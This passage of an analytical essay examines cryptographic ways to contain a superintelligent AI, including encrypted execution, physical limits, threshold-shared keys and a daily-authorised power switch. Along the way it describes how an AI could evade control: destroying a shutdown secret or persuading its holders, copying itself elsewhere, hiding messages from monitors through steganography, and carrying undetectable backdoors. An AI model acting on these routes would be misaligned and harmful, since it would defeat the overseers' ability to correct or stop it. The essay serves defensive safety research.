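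They also write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try every key. They calculate that this would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years for a 256-bit key if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor. That figure applies to a symmetric cipher with no shortcut, but the signatures they suggest use RSA or elliptic curves, which have known shortcuts. The best published method for ordinary computers needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. At one step per clock tick, the same processors would finish in about 3.5 billion years, and a large quantum computer would need far less time. One-time authentication tags would avoid assuming that a mathematical problem is hard to solve, but the controller would have to keep a key secret.

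A more ordinary weakness of the prototype is that it runs on Linux. The security chip can confirm that the controller has loaded the approved copy of Linux, but not that this copy is free of flaws. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that let a program gain privileges it should not have. An attacker would need to get some code running on the controller before using one, but the number shows how many flaws an unverified kernel can contain. A small verified kernel such as seL4 would be a better choice.

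In one test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, planned routes across grids with blocked squares. On its own, it succeeded 90 percent of the time on 3×3 grids, 70 percent on 5×5 and 10 percent on 7×7. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for new ones, it succeeded every time. In other tests, the controller did not load altered files and denied an unauthorised program access to the controls. The mechanism catches mistakes and simple tampering, but no capable attacker has tried to break it.

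Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, describe a similar gate for AI agents that use software tools. It translates each proposed action into logical formulas, and a solver blocks the action if it conflicts with fixed security rules. In their financial-transfer test, the core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average and no attack succeeded. They also treat the AI as a superhuman adversary, but they describe more accurately what such a proof can offer, stating that the gate itself must remain intact and that they claim no protection against physical tampering or side channels.

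### Running an AI under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. RSA in its simplest form can do this for multiplication. With the public number 3,233 from the earlier example, encrypting a number means raising it to the 17th power and keeping the remainder after division by 3,233. The numbers 2 and 3 become 1,752 and 1,211. A computer without access to the original numbers can multiply these and take the remainder again, which gives 824, the encryption of 6. The owner of the private key can then decrypt it.

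Fully homomorphic schemes handle both addition and multiplication, so they can run any program. Craig Gentry published the first one in 2009. In 2010 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using such a scheme to contain a dangerous AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the arrangement as one in which the AI's predictions and actions come out encrypted, and a human operator with the secret key decides when to decrypt them.

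The safety argument is a reduction to the security of the encryption. Suppose someone encrypts either a dangerous AI or a harmless program of the same size, and a computer runs the encrypted program for a fixed number of steps. If the AI could affect the computer or its surroundings in any way that people could detect, they could tell which program was running, and would have broken the encryption. As long as the encryption holds, the AI can have no detectable influence until somebody decrypts its output.

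Encrypting the AI would also close the covert channels that cross an air gap. A computer running an encrypted AI performs the same operations on random-looking numbers whatever the AI is computing, so the AI cannot control the machine's heat, sound or radio signals.

However, the protection is only computational. A short key encrypts a huge program, so by Shannon's theorem the ciphertext contains enough information for an unbounded adversary to learn about the program. Most practical schemes depend on structured lattices, and AI has already found a faster, though still impractical, quantum attack on that family. If a superintelligence could solve the underlying problem, the security proof would no longer apply, because it assumes the problem is hard. The AI might still be unable to get out, since from the inside it sees its own data and not the ciphertext, but there would be no proof that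 it couldn't.

Multi-party computation can provide the same kind of container without assuming that any computational problem is hard, if the owner splits the AI's program into shares that several holders run together. It is usually much faster than fully homomorphic encryption, which can slow a program by a factor of thousands or more. But it still has its usual requirements, including a limit on how many holders collude and one-time pads for the messages between them.

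Both methods also prevent anyone from monitoring the AI as it runs, and monitoring is one of the main protections AI companies now use. An operator who decrypts an answer is then in the same position as the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game.

### Whether the limits of computation matter in practice

Genewein and colleagues list physical limits that would constrain any intelligence. Information cannot travel faster than light. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space with a given energy.

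Landauer's principle shows how much such a limit can help a defender. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a computer erased one bit for each key it tried, trying all 2¹²⁸ keys of AES-128 would take about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly 1 percent of the electricity the world generates in a year. A very powerful AI might be able to obtain that much energy. Trying every 256-bit key would take 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is trillions of times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle use less energy, and a quantum search for a 256-bit key would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps.

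That limit applies only to an attacker who searches through keys. Complexity theorists, who study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, might be able to prove that there is no faster way, but most of the limits they would need are unproven. AI refuted one such conjectured limit, the exponential time hypothesis, without making any practical problem easier. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every possibility only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

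A true theorem can also fail to make a practical problem hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers the argument that AI cannot become very powerful because most interesting problems get steeply harder as they grow. The theorems behind this argument usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in general, yet people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest. An agent can also change the problem to an easier one, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor for robots to follow.

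This reply works well for planning and engineering, where a nearly optimal answer is almost as good as the best one. It is weaker for cryptography, which relies on problems that seem hard in typical cases, not only in the worst ones, and where a nearly correct key usually decrypts nothing.

The essay's better argument against relying on ciphers is that attackers go around them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had intercepted computers in the post to implant hardware and had tapped private fibre links between data centres. The essay concludes that the difficulty of factoring is "often among the least of the factors" in a system's security. It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could take over without solving every hard problem efficiently, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

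In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, one contributor expects some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence but doubts that this matters. They argue that an AI able to take a computer and its owner apart atom by atom would not need to crack the key to the owner's bitcoin wallet. That holds if the AI's only goal is to get the owner out of the way, but destroying the computer would not help it get the bitcoin. Likewise, destroying a missile that needs a launch code would not help it launch the missile.

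A real superintelligence would probably fall well short of the unbounded adversary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several ceilings that a self-improving AI might hit first, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. It warns against assuming that such an AI would become omniscient or perfectly rational. This is mildly encouraging for computational security, but nobody knows where those ceilings are. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to work out from the fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing. The fundamental limits are most useful to defenders when a safeguard rests directly on one of them, as the one-time pad does.

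### Physics that nobody has discovered

AIvan eventually invents new physics, and nobody can rule that out. It would threaten some safeguards much more than others:

| Safeguard | What new physics would have to allow |
|---|---|
| One-time pad or secret sharing | Reading the key or the shares from a distance, or predicting the random source |
| Long symmetric key | Searching far more cheaply than known physics permits |
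| Quantum key distribution | Measuring photons without disturbing them |
| Relativistic separation | Signalling faster than light |
| Shielded room | A signal that passes through the shielding |

Shannon's theorem doesn't depend on physics, so the ciphertext 1101 will still fit all 16 four-bit messages equally well, whatever AIvan discovers. But Alice has to store her key physically, as ink on paper or charge in a chip, and AIvan might use new physics to read it through a wall.

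Physics might even allow calculations that no ordinary computer could complete in any amount of time. Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics of this kind. A machine that exploited such physics might break every cipher that relies on computational difficulty, but perfect secrecy would still hold.

An overlooked effect of known physics seems a more urgent worry than new physics. The wartime cipher mixer leaked through ordinary electromagnetism, and its makers had not checked for such leaks. A confined AI would also find it hard to discover new physics. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments take real time when nobody can simulate them precisely, and that building equipment takes time, energy and materials. An AI with its own laboratories would have a much better chance, so access to laboratories is worth controlling.

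### What a secret or a shared key could protect

A launch key is the most favourable case. It is short, people rarely need it, and they can keep its shares in separate safes with no computer attached. An AI with fewer shares than the threshold could not work out the key, however intelligent it was. The weapon must also be engineered so that it cannot fire without the key. The main remaining danger is deception, such as a false warning of an attack that convinces the holders to launch.

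Model weights are harder to protect because people want to use them all the time. Secret sharing can protect a stored copy, but the weights normally have to be in a computer's memory in readable form while the model runs. Anyone who takes over that computer, which could include the AI itself, can copy them. Once someone has taken over the computer, limiting outgoing data helps more than secrecy. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the protection must work every time.

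If people need a secret to shut an AI down, the AI can stay on by destroying the secret or by persuading enough of its holders to refuse. It would be safer to require permission to continue, because the AI would then stop if the secret were lost. For example, a simple switch could cut the AI's power every midnight unless the switch received a one-time authentication tag for the next day's date. An AI without the key would have almost no chance of forging the tag, however much it computed. If the tags were computed modulo a prime near 2¹²⁸, each day's key would take 32 bytes, and ten years of keys would fit into 117 kilobytes. Five officials could split each key so that three of them had to take part to issue a tag.

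Gruetzemacher recommends related measures, including hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation for autonomous systems and physical switches for quickly shutting down energy infrastructure. The mathematics covers only the cryptographic tag. For a shutdown to work, the switch must also control all of the AI's power, and the AI must not have copied itself elsewhere.

The officials must also be willing to withhold the tag. A country that depended on an AI to run its hospitals might keep issuing the tag long after it had reason to stop. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down power infrastructure could itself cause a catastrophe, and argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they have prepared food, medicine and backup power.

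### Harm that needs no secret

An AI in charge of a power grid or a hospital's medicine purchases can do harm without stealing a key. A rule-enforcing gate could block certain dangerous commands, but the AI could still misuse its authority without breaking any of the gate's rules. To prevent all misuse, people would have to write a rule against every form of it, which Wang and colleagues assume they can do. The alternative is to give the AI less authority and accept that it will be less useful.

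Permitted outputs can also cause harm, as could happen when an engineer carries a program out of an isolated laboratory and installs it. An output may also contain a hidden message. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks for mathematical limits on what AI systems can hide. The first group of questions is about steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. An AI could use it to communicate without a monitor noticing, and information-theoretic security could then protect the AI from its overseers. In theory, no monitor can detect the message, however much computing power it has, if the sender and receiver share a secret key and the text has exactly the same statistics as ordinary text.

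UK AISI asks how much information a model could conceal in this way and whether today's models could learn to do it. Strong methods usually require a longer chain of calculation than a language model does internally, though recent experiments show that models can develop ciphers without being taught. The institute also wants proofs about countermeasures, such as having another system paraphrase the text. Paraphrasing can destroy a hidden message even if nobody has detected it, but it would not remove a message carried by the meaning of the text, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

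UK AISI's other questions concern backdoors, changes to a model that make it behave differently when it meets a particular trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone could insert a backdoor that no efficient inspection would find, provided that a certain lattice problem is hard to solve. Their method needs a model with a special mathematical structure, and UK AISI asks whether a more general method exists and whether further training would remove such backdoors. The difficulty of the lattice problem keeps defenders from finding the backdoor, but homomorphic encryption relies on the same family of problems. An AI that learned to solve them could help inspectors find the backdoor but would also break the encrypted container.
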